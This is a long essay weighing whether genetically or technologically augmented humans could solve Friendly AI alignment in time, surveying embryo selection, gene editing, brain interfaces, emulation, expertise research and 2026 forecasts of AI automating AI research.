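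Real clinics would achieve smaller gains than the table shows, because it assumes that the best embryo always becomes a child. Some embryos do not survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry. The independent writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With the best score available in 2016, they reduced the gain from about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7. The scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry. Herasight's predictor kept about two-thirds of its effect in African Americans and somewhat less in East Asian Americans.

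Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' figures. Herasight kept its scoring method secret, although its researchers reached similar conclusions with a weaker predictor built from published data. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before parents use it, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products. Many researchers advise caution even about scores for disease. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a 2026 study of breast cancer risk, found that differences between embryos were usually modest and did not support using such scores on their own in everyday care.

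One round of selection cannot produce strong augmentation, however these disputes are resolved. Even selecting from a thousand embryos with the accuracy assumed in 2014 would gain 24 points. With the 2025–26 predictor, a gain of 50 points would require an embryo 10.5 SDs above its siblings, and a couple would need more than 10²⁵ embryos to expect one. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

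### Repeating the choice in the laboratory

Repeated selection avoids the need for so many embryos. Shulman described the idea in 2009, and his paper with Bostrom sets out the steps. Technicians score a number of embryos and keep the best. They take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less. They then combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos, and repeat the process until enough genetic change has accumulated. Only embryos from the last round become children.

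Each round starts where the previous one ended. At an accuracy of 0.45, choosing the best of ten adds about 7 points, so seven rounds might add 50. At six months a round, this would take three and a half years and perhaps a few hundred embryos. The gain per round would probably shrink, because selection uses up the variation it depends on. The score would also become less reliable. It relies partly on harmless variants that people usually inherit with the useful ones, and each reshuffling of the DNA separates some of these pairs.

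A 50-point gain would still be modest augmentation in a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100. To approach 200, the technicians would need either donors whose children would average about 150 anyway, or about twice as much selection. Both are possible in principle, but nobody has tested a polygenic score on people so far outside the normal range.

More selection would also magnify side effects. Carmi Lab points out that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes with higher risks of anorexia and autism. Herasight found no increase in autistic symptoms among American children with higher scores, which is reassuring for a gain of 7 points but much less so for a gain of 50 or 100, at which a correlation too small to detect today could become important. Inbreeding is another danger. To address it, Shulman and Bostrom proposed using many donors or selecting partly against harmful recessive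 variants. In either case, the children would be less closely related to the people raising them.

Benson-Tilsen calculates the gain differently but gets a similar figure. He starts from a public polygenic score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is at least one-third. Raising a genome's score by 10 SDs would then raise expected IQ by more than 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. He thinks several techniques could do this without growing an embryo in every round of selection. In iterated meiotic selection, researchers would make cultured cells go through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, then pick the best results, combine them and repeat the process. He estimates very roughly that this would cost $100,000 and take a few months, but only after somebody learns to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish. In chromosome selection,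 technicians would assemble a genome from the best chromosomes of several donors.

For all of these techniques, the hard part is turning the chosen cell into a healthy baby. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, and eggs and sperm each have a particular pattern of marks. A cell with the wrong marks may not develop, or may develop into a sick child, even if its genome is excellent. Biologists have not solved this problem, which Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck.

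Researchers have got much further in growing eggs from the skin cells of mice than from those of humans. By 2016, a Japanese team had bred live young from eggs grown from mouse skin cells. In 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University placed the nuclei of human skin cells in donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard about half of the skin cells' chromosomes. Some of the eggs grew for several days after fertilisation, but their chromosomes were abnormal. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first live human birth from eggs or sperm derived from stem cells.

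A single birth of this kind would fall far short of repeated selection, which needs the whole cycle to work reliably many times in a row. Branwen thought the laboratory work was so difficult that he ruled the method out for the decade after 2016, and he made no forecast beyond that. He thought stem-cell eggs might sooner be used to give couples several hundred embryos for a single round of selection, which would be easier. By the formula, the best of 500 embryos would gain about 14 points with the 2025–26 predictor, still a modest augmentation.

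Public opinion may also hold the method back. Surveys cited on the EA Forum found that 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared these figures to attitudes towards IVF before 1978, when the first IVF baby was born and approval rose sharply. If the comparison holds, opposition might fade after a few healthy births, but some parents would have to use the method before that happened.

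MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that repeated selection might be the only form of augmentation, apart from whole brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds of building Friendly AI first.

### Editing an embryo or writing its genome

Unlike selection, editing would not depend on which variants the parents have. CRISPR-Cas9, the best-known tool, finds a chosen place in the genome and cuts both strands of the DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and other scientists condemned the experiment, partly because nobody knew what else the cuts had changed. Later work showed that such cuts could cause an embryo to lose a whole chromosome.

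A newer technique, base editing, changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that two teams used it on human embryos in 2026 with unprecedented precision. Dieter Egli of Columbia University, whose earlier work had revealed the lost chromosomes, led one of them. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that Egli's team found that messenger RNA, the usual way to get an editor into an embryo, was harming the embryos, so they supplied the editor as a ready-made protein instead. The embryos survived much longer, and the team detected no damage to their chromosomes. Egli and his colleagues nevertheless wrote that clinical use "remains premature".

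Even with precise editing, the main obstacle to raising intelligence is that thousands of variants affect IQ and each has a tiny effect. Branwen estimated that a typical useful variant adds about 0.2 IQ points and that perhaps five edits to one embryo would be safe. Five edits would therefore add one point if all of them changed variants that affect the brain. But a polygenic score often includes a variant that has no effect itself and only sits near the one that does. Branwen estimated that as few as one in ten of the listed variants might be the right one, which would reduce the expected gain from five edits to 0.1 points.

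By the same figures, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits if geneticists knew exactly which variants to change, and 2,500 if they did not. In 2019 the record for edits in one cell rose from about 60 to about 2,600, but the researchers were changing many copies of the same repeated sequence. Raising intelligence would mean changing hundreds of different places, each with its own risk of error. Benson-Tilsen proposes editing stem cells instead of embryos, so that scientists could check the result and discard the failures. This would make the errors easier to manage, but it brings back the problem of giving the cell the right chemical marks.

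Several companies want to edit embryos that will become children. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. It also describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, convened by Benson-Tilsen's organisation, where about 100 people discussed making children smarter as well as healthier. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which NPR visited in New York for *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin's scientists were testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, hoping to prevent inherited diseases such as Huntington's. NPR said the work was at a very early stage and that American law forbids making babies from edited embryos. According to Hunt, about 70 countries have laws against it.

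Some diseases are much easier to target than intelligence, because one wrong letter of DNA can cause them and one edit may correct it. A company could succeed with Huntington's disease and still have no way to raise intelligence. Its success would help mainly by showing that edited children can be healthy and by making regulators more willing to allow the next step.

If an embryo needs thousands of edits, it may be simpler to write the whole genome. Genome synthesis builds DNA chemically, letter by letter, so a designer could choose the best-scoring version at every position. Branwen considered it more predictable than repeated selection because its price had fallen steadily for decades and many industries want cheaper DNA. Extrapolating from the price trend up to 2017, he expected a complete human genome to cost $10–30 million around 2035, and very loosely estimated that the method would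 arrive between 2030 and 2040. A synthetic genome would also need the right chemical marks before it could develop into a child.

### Methods that work on adults

A method that works on adults would remove the twenty-year wait and let its developers choose whom to augment. They could choose a volunteer who is already one of the best researchers in the field, whereas an embryo may grow up to dislike mathematics. The volunteer could also consent, and could start from an IQ of 150 instead of 100, so a smaller gain would be enough.

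Gene editing in the adult brain would put the same useful variants into the neurons of a living person. In 2025 doctors used base editing to treat a baby with a severe metabolic disease, but this required one correction in the liver, which gene therapies reach fairly easily. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of different edits in billions of brain cells, behind a barrier that keeps most large molecules in the blood out of the brain. Editors also damage some of the DNA they reach, and doctors can't discard badly edited cells in a living brain as they could in a laboratory.

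The edits would do less in an adult even if they all worked. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is forming and are inactive afterwards. Some cells would receive no edits, and the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily would be over. Benson-Tilsen therefore sets an optimistic ceiling of 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. This would raise a researcher with an IQ of 150 to between 180 and 195, close to the highest of anyone who has lived. The ceiling is his guess, and no experiment has raised the intelligence of a healthy adult by editing brain cells.

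He also describes two more speculative ways to change an adult's brain. One would use signalling molecules to switch on whole networks of genes, perhaps restoring the adult's childhood capacity to learn. The other would transplant more than 100 million lab-grown neurons. Biologists do not yet know how to grow good enough neurons, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones.

Brain-computer interfaces have the advantage that many paralysed people already use them to move a cursor or produce speech, though these uses restore lost abilities rather than enhance normal ones. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the interfaces were unlikely to lead to superhuman intelligence. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he cited the health risks of surgery and the difficulty of improving on the eyes and ears. Yudkowsky and Soares later made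 an argument similar to the second point.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that connecting a brain to a computer does not obviously help, because no programmer knows what the computer should do with the signals. He is more hopeful about connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can learn to use each other. About half of the human brain is long-distance wiring, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that communication between distant regions is valuable. Electronic links between regions could be faster and take up less space. This fits one of the exceptions to Algernon's law, because evolution could not use metal wires.

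The difficulty with brain implants is the number of connections. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants have fewer than 10,000 and thinks a large effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Present electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so adding a million of them in the same way would do serious harm. The first participant in the BrainGate trial received about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 in 2024. If every further tenfold increase also takes 20 years, implants will reach a million in about 2084. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, though, and well-funded companies may go faster. A link between two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, which the same trend would reach in the 2040s, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a link would make them much better at solving philosophical problems.

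Whole brain emulation would also avoid the wait for a child to grow up, because the copied person would already be an adult. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the field into three parts: recording the activity of neurons, mapping their connections, and building computer models from the results. Mapping has advanced the most. In 2024, an international consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Other scientists used the map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many.

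A wiring map alone would not be enough to reproduce a researcher's mind. Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists understand a good deal about what happens in a neuron within one second, but very little about changes that take longer than about five seconds. Learning and sustained thought depend on these slower changes. An emulation that left them out might react to a question but be unable to spend a week working on a problem. Developers would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded, because a full test would be extremely expensive and nobody knows exactly what the smaller parts should do when tested separately.

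Emulation carries two further risks. The brain regions most involved in motivation have a more varied structure than the cortex and would take more work to copy, so an early emulation might think like the original person but want different things. A partly successful project could also give AI developers a major advance, leaving less time to build Friendly AI. Selecting embryos or editing adult neurons would carry much less risk of this, because the result would still be a biological brain.

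### The earliest dates

The dates in the final table are early estimates that assume researchers overcome the main obstacle. For embryo methods, the date is twenty years after conception. The estimate for repeated selection assumes that technicians begin in 2033, the year of the Metaculus forecast, and succeed in seven six-month rounds. The estimate for germline editing assumes that hundreds of safe edits become possible in 2035, though there is no evidence for this yet. The estimate for genome synthesis uses Branwen's range. AI may well speed up the laboratory work for all of these methods, but not the time children take to grow up.

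Of the strong methods, adult gene editing could produce augmented adults the soonest. New gene therapies commonly take ten years or more to get from animal experiments to approval, so a programme that started in 2027 might treat its first researchers in the late 2030s if every stage went well. This is much less likely than it may appear, because the programme would have to deliver the edits, make enough of them and keep them safe, all at once, and its best result would barely count as strong augmentation. The mid-2050s are a more defensible early date to plan around for the first strongly augmented researchers, and even this depends on a breakthrough in the next ten years.

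| Method | Expected gain | Main obstacle | Earliest adult researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection, one round | About 6 to 7 IQ points from 5 to 10 embryos | Too few embryos and imperfect scores | 2045, with modest augmentation only |
| Repeated selection | About 50 points from seven rounds, possibly more | Making healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells | About 2057 |
| Germline editing | At most 1 point from 5 edits; 50 points from 250 to 2,500 | Identifying the right variants and making many safe edits; legal bans | About 2055 |
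| Genome synthesis | At least as much as repeated selection | Cost, errors and the chemical marks on DNA | 2050 to 2060 |
| Gene editing in adult brains | Up to 30 to 45 points, on an optimistic guess | Getting hundreds of edits into billions of neurons | Late 2030s, if every stage succeeds |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Unknown | Too few connections, and electrodes that kill neurons | 2080s on the trend since 2004; 2040s for a link between two people |
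| Whole brain emulation | Unknown, but includes greater speed and copying | Scale, and ignorance of the slower processes in neurons | No sound basis for a date |

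## Whether augmented people would still need ten years to become experts

Even if the first strongly augmented people reach adulthood in the mid-2050s, they will have to learn the field before they can contribute to it. *E* in the inequality is the number of years this takes. Yudkowsky relied on the ten-year rule, stated near the end of his chapter, that nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field without at least ten years of effort.

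He was writing about ordinary researchers. He thought that the knowledge needed for Friendly AI already existed but was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, AI and other fields, with no curriculum to bring it together. Anyone who might make progress would therefore have to start training full-time years before the world urgently needed them. He did not think money could make up for a late start. He expected that if a foundation offered a hundred million dollars for the work, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant and then produce a mess of false solutions. Augmented people would face the same delay unless they learned much faster than everyone else.

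### Where the ten years come from

The psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase suggested in 1973 that becoming a chess grandmaster takes a decade of intense commitment. They also roughly estimated that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying chess, and a strong club player 1,000 to 5,000 (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007, *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*). They accepted that inherited ability might matter too.

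John Hayes, whom Yudkowsky cites for the ten-year rule, studied how far into their careers composers wrote outstanding pieces, which he defined as those with at least five recordings on sale. Of about 500 such pieces by 76 composers, only three came before the tenth year, and those came in the eighth or ninth. He later found a shorter wait of about six years among painters.

Yudkowsky's example is Mozart, who by his account began composing symphonies at four and needed another 13 years to write outstanding ones. (Mozart actually wrote his first symphony at eight, though he was composing short pieces by about five.) Those 13 years, from age four to 17, include most of his childhood, so we can't infer from them how long an adult with his ability would have needed.

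The 10,000-hour figure became famous through K. Anders Ericsson, who with two colleagues asked student violinists in 1993 how much they had practised in each year of their lives. By the age of 20, the best students had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600, according to *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014). Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for activities designed specifically to improve performance, and argued that differences in the amount of it largely explain who excels. He later wrote that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions. But the violinists' 10,000 hours was an average, not a minimum, so some of the best had presumably practised for less.

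### How much people differ

Gobet and Campitelli tested the chess estimate with a questionnaire asking 104 players in Buenos Aires how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives. For 34 of them, the researchers could calculate the total hours spent by the time the player reached master level. The average was 11,053 hours, near the bottom of Simon and Chase's range. The fastest player had needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players had put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. Imperfect memory of past practice probably explains some of the spread, but hardly an eightfold difference.

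Ten thousand hours over ten years is about 19 hours a week. At that pace, the fastest player would have become a master in three years.

Several grandmasters have also taken less than ten calendar years. Bobby Fischer achieved his first grandmaster result nine years after learning the game. Ruslan Ponomariov and Peter Leko both started at seven and became grandmasters at 14. Magnus Carlsen hardly played until he was eight and became a grandmaster at 13, so he needed little more than five years. Ten years is a fair estimate for a typical strong player, but some of the most able have needed only about half as long.

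Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies of 11,135 people to calculate how much of the variation in people's performance is associated with differences in deliberate practice. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected results as 14 per cent overall, with 24 per cent for games, 23 for music, 20 for sports, 5 for education and 1 for professions. The figure for professions would be the most relevant to research, but it comes from only 321 people.

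Training could still matter a great deal despite this result. If every physicist needed exactly ten years of training and had completed it, training would explain none of the differences between physicists, but the ten years would still be necessary. Hambrick and colleagues regard it as uncontroversial that people acquire expertise gradually. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that hours of practice determine who excels, but much weaker evidence against a minimum training time.

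Ericsson never accepted the result, but his critics have the stronger argument. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson (2020) objected that they had defined deliberate practice too broadly by including activities such as attending lectures. He had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies on similar grounds. Hambrick and colleagues point out that the rejected studies included several of his own, which he had cited for years as evidence for his view. In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study with a double-blind procedure and could not reproduce its core finding.

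The dispute matters here because Ericsson's theory gave cognitive talent no role. If he was right, raising someone's cognitive ability would not make them a better researcher, and there would be no reason to augment anyone. A critic who accepts that augmented people would be exceptionally able, but insists that they would still need ten years, must therefore rely on a weaker version of the rule. The chess data suggest that a weaker version would have to allow for very large differences in how quickly people become experts. They do not show that intelligence causes those differences, because Gobet and Campitelli did not measure their players' intelligence.

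### Why scientists now start later

Becoming an expert is harder for scientists than for chess players, who can become masters without leaving their own discipline and whose body of knowledge grows slowly. In *Age and Great Invention*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Nobody in his data made a great achievement before 19, and only 7 per cent did so by 26, the age at which Einstein and Dirac made major contributions.

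Part of the increase occurred simply because the population grew older. To separate this from a real change in scientists' careers, Jones modelled the chance that an innovation came from someone of age *a* as

*p*(*a*) × *x*(*a*) / sum of *p* × *x* over all ages

where *p*(*a*) is the share of the population at that age and *x*(*a*) is the average ability of people of that age to produce a great innovation. Using census data for the American innovators, he estimated that the typical career of active research began at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000. He found no compensating gain later in life. As he told the Kellogg School of Management (2011), scientists who spend more of their lives in training have less time left for innovation.

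Jones's explanation is that each generation has more existing knowledge to learn before it can add anything new. He tested the importance of training by looking at the world wars, which interrupted the education of many future scientists. Those scientists had to make up the lost training afterwards. If they had only needed to grow older, the interruption would not have mattered so much. This is encouraging for augmentation, which could probably speed up learning but not ageing.

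How much scientists need to learn also depends on the state of their field. *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) found that the age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work varied more between periods than between disciplines, and followed changes in training and in the share of theoretical work. In physics, the share of laureates who had done this work by the age of 30 peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, during the quantum revolution (Live Science, *The Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Modern Life*). Weinberg suggested that young physicists may have done better partly because they had never learned the older ideas. According to Scientific American, the two researchers expect theory to favour the young and experimental work to require more accumulated knowledge.

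Friendly AI might be a field in which a brilliant newcomer can reach the frontier within a few years. Yudkowsky described it as largely a theoretical problem, and it has no standard theory that every student must master. But much of the alignment research of the 2020s consists of experiments on large neural networks. Someone who joins the field in the 2050s may also have several more decades of results to absorb, unless a new theory has made most of them irrelevant.

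### What greater ability could shorten

An augmented person could speed up some parts of the training much more than others. Let *L* be the years an ordinary able person spends absorbing known material, *k* the number of times faster the augmented person learns it, and *W* the years that faster learning does not affect. Then

*E* = *L*/*k* + *W*

Suppose the ten years consist of six years of absorbing material and four years of everything else. Someone who learns twice as fast needs seven years. Someone who learns 3.7 times as fast, which is the ratio between the average and the fastest of the Argentinian masters, needs 5.6 years. Even instant learning would leave four years. Further increases in *k* soon bring little benefit, so most of the disagreement should be about *W*.

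Waiting for experiments belongs in *W*. An apprentice researcher learns partly by training networks and seeing what happens, and a large network can take months to train. A cleverer apprentice would choose more informative experiments and so need fewer, but could not make each one run faster without more computers. Learning to work with colleagues and to judge which problems are worth years of effort probably also takes time that textbooks can't reduce.

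The lack of a curriculum is harder to classify. It has eased since 2006, and newcomers to alignment can now use textbooks, online courses and mentored research programmes lasting a few months. These teach what others have tried, but not how to build Friendly AI, because nobody knows how. An augmented person would have to work out what to learn as well as learn it, and greater intelligence should help with both.

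Poor feedback is a more serious problem than the lack of textbooks. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan worked. A researcher can test parts of a design for a Friendly superintelligence on weaker systems, but cannot find out whether the whole design works without building it. By 2019, Ericsson and his colleagues had concluded that Scrabble players could not do deliberate practice, because Scrabble has no professional coaches. By that standard, Friendly AI researchers cannot do it either. The ten-year rule is based on fields with acknowledged masters, so it may underestimate the time needed in a field that has none.

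We can put rough numbers on Yudkowsky's trade-off between faster learning and a longer wait for the method. In repeated embryo selection, an extra round takes about six months and adds about 7 IQ points. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each extra round lets the person learn 10 per cent faster. If *L* is six years, the first extra round would save six and a half months of learning, slightly more than the time it takes. The second would save slightly less than six months, so faster learning alone would not justify the delay.

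His claim is therefore correct, but it matters less than it seems. Developers would want strong augmentation anyway, and people that able would probably learn fast as well, so the developers would not need to increase learning speed separately. A child would also do much of the learning while growing up, and learning faster would not make the child an adult any sooner. The trade-off would be most serious for an augmented adult who knew nothing about AI, and the developers could avoid that problem by augmenting someone who already knew the field.

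### A child who trains while growing up

In the illustration that gave a total of 43 years, the augmented child starts serious training at 13 and becomes an expert at 23, so the ten-year rule adds only five years after childhood. If the child learned twice as fast, training would take seven years and end at 20, and the total would fall to 40 years. At six times the ordinary speed, training would end at 18 and the total would be 38 years. Learning even faster would save nothing unless the child started research before adulthood. Childhood accounts for 18 of the 43 years, so it is a much bigger obstacle than the ten-year rule.

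This calculation assumes that a year of study at 13 is worth as much as a year at 20. Some chess data suggest that it is worth less. Gobet and Campitelli cite figures on grandmasters and international masters from Nikolai Krogius, a Soviet grandmaster and psychologist. One group started playing at six and a half on average and reached their first grandmaster result at 22.8. Another started at 13.6 and reached it at 25.3. The first group started seven years earlier but reached that result only two and a half years younger. If five years of early study in AI had the same proportional effect, they would save less than two years, and the total would rise from 43 years to about 46. But the comparison probably understates the benefit of starting early, because slow learners who started late may have given up before reaching the level needed to be counted.

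Starting early may have more effect on the level a person finally reaches. Among the Argentinian players, 24 per cent of those who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with about 2 per cent of those who began later. Starting age was still linked to rating after Gobet and Campitelli controlled for total hours of practice. Burgoyne (2019) found that players who started seriously at a younger age reached higher peak ratings, even after controlling for experience. Neither result proves that starting early was the cause, since talented children may become serious about chess sooner.

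Research on the very best performers suggests that early specialisation has a drawback. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic athletes, chess players and composers. In chess, the world's top ten players under 14 and the later top ten adults were nearly 90 per cent different people. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates had less impact early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. Compared with winners of Germany's highest national science award, German laureates had taken longer to become professors and had spent more time on other disciplines and on work outside science.

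The differences were moderate. For work in other disciplines, the effect was 0.58 SDs, so if both groups follow a bell curve, the average laureate had done more of it than about 72 per cent of the comparison group. Güllich and colleagues were also comparing the best with the nearly best. In sport, where they had the most data, the odds of competing internationally as an adult were still about 49 times as high for teenagers who had competed internationally as for other young athletes. Early success is a good sign, and the review does not show that holding a child back would help. It does suggest that a programme to produce exceptional researchers should not teach its children only AI. A broad education would be less of a detour for Friendly AI than for most fields, because the relevant knowledge comes from so many disciplines.

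In the 43-year example, the augmented people finish a Friendly AI at 33. Nobel laureates were older on average when they did their prize-winning work: 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine, according to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*. The table shows several timetables for a child born at the end of 2036, when the example assumes the method starts to work.

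| Timetable | Age when the decisive work is done | Year |
|---|---|---|
| The youngest age in Jones's data | 19 | 2055 |
| Einstein and Dirac | 26 | 2062 |
| The 43-year example | 33 | 2069 |
| The average physics laureate | 38 | 2074 |

Strongly augmented people might beat Einstein's timetable, but even a record-breaking 19-year-old would not finish before 2055. The example is also somewhat optimistic compared with ordinary laureates, most of whom solved a much smaller problem than Friendly AI.

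### An adult who already knows the field

If the method works on adults and the developers choose an experienced alignment researcher, *A* is zero and the researcher has already done most of *E*. The researcher would still have to recover from the treatment, learn to use the new abilities and perhaps go back over old problems. Nobody has done this, so any figure is a guess, but a year seems reasonable. With the same 10 years to develop the method and 10 years of research as before, the total is 10 + 1 + 10, or 21 years, and the work would end in 2047 instead of 2069. The total would be 30 years if the augmented adult had to learn the field from the beginning and the ten-year rule applied in full.

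The researcher would still need ten years of training, but could complete it while biologists are developing the method. A 25-year-old who started on alignment at the end of 2026 would be a 35-year-old expert at the end of 2036. Jones estimated that by the end of the twentieth century, the ability to produce great achievements peaked at nearly 40, so the treatment would come at a good time. But somebody has to keep training ordinary researchers in the meantime, as Yudkowsky advised.

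An experienced researcher may have learned the wrong things. If Friendly AI requires as sharp a break with current ideas as quantum mechanics made with earlier physics, ten years in the field could be a hindrance, as Weinberg suggested knowledge of the older physics was in the 1920s. The researcher will also have formed concepts and habits with an unaugmented brain, and might have to rebuild many of them. Developers could reduce the risk by choosing several volunteers with different approaches, including one or two from neighbouring fields such as mathematics. Even if half the old training proved useless and took five years to replace, the total would be 25 years, still 18 fewer than for the child.

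Whole brain emulation would reduce the delay further, because an emulated expert would start with everything the original person knew. An emulation running at ten times the speed of a brain could also fit ten years of reading and thinking into one. It would still have to wait for experiments, and each month of waiting would feel like ten.

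## How much time AI progress leaves, and whether AI could do the alignment research first

In the examples so far, an augmented adult who already knows the field finishes a Friendly AI after 21 years, and an augmented child after 43. Whether either is soon enough depends on *D*, the number of years until the deadline. Estimates of *D* have fallen a lot since Yudkowsky wrote his draft.

Between 2006 and 2013, most people who considered the question expected human-level AI to take decades. The typical respondent to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey of AI researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence within another 30 years. A 43-year programme that began in 2006 would have finished in 2049, so on these forecasts augmented people had a reasonable chance of being ready. Vinge, however, had written in 1993 that he would be surprised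 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By late 2026, some of the forecasters who follow AI most closely were debating whether the important dates would fall in 2027 or 2028.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At that rate of doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in about September 2027 and a working year about 12 months later.

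AI also does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes most of the company's new code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as before, though the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

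More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, so METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

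Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. METR, which saw the internal figures, was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196*, one of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletters.

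Results on ordinary work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the time horizon greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. Using company data, he calculates that agents are 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measure are more than 30 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates would predict.

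Part of the difference comes from requiring 80 per cent reliability, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Even if Naam is right about the 16 minutes, about 13 doublings would extend the horizon to a working year. If the horizon doubled once a year, less than a third as fast as METR measured, agents would reach 80 per cent reliability on year-long tasks at the end of 2039. A child born at the end of 2036, when the earlier example assumes that strong augmentation starts to work, would then be three years old.

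The most detailed forecasts are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Among their methods, a straight-line extrapolation of research ability gives mid-2027, and an extrapolation of how much AI staff say the models help them gives mid-2028. The median is February 2027 in the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate for Anthropic.

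These methods are less independent than they look, because METR's report was the largest single reason for the new forecast. The public version of that report also lacks most of its evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

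### From automated research to AI beyond control

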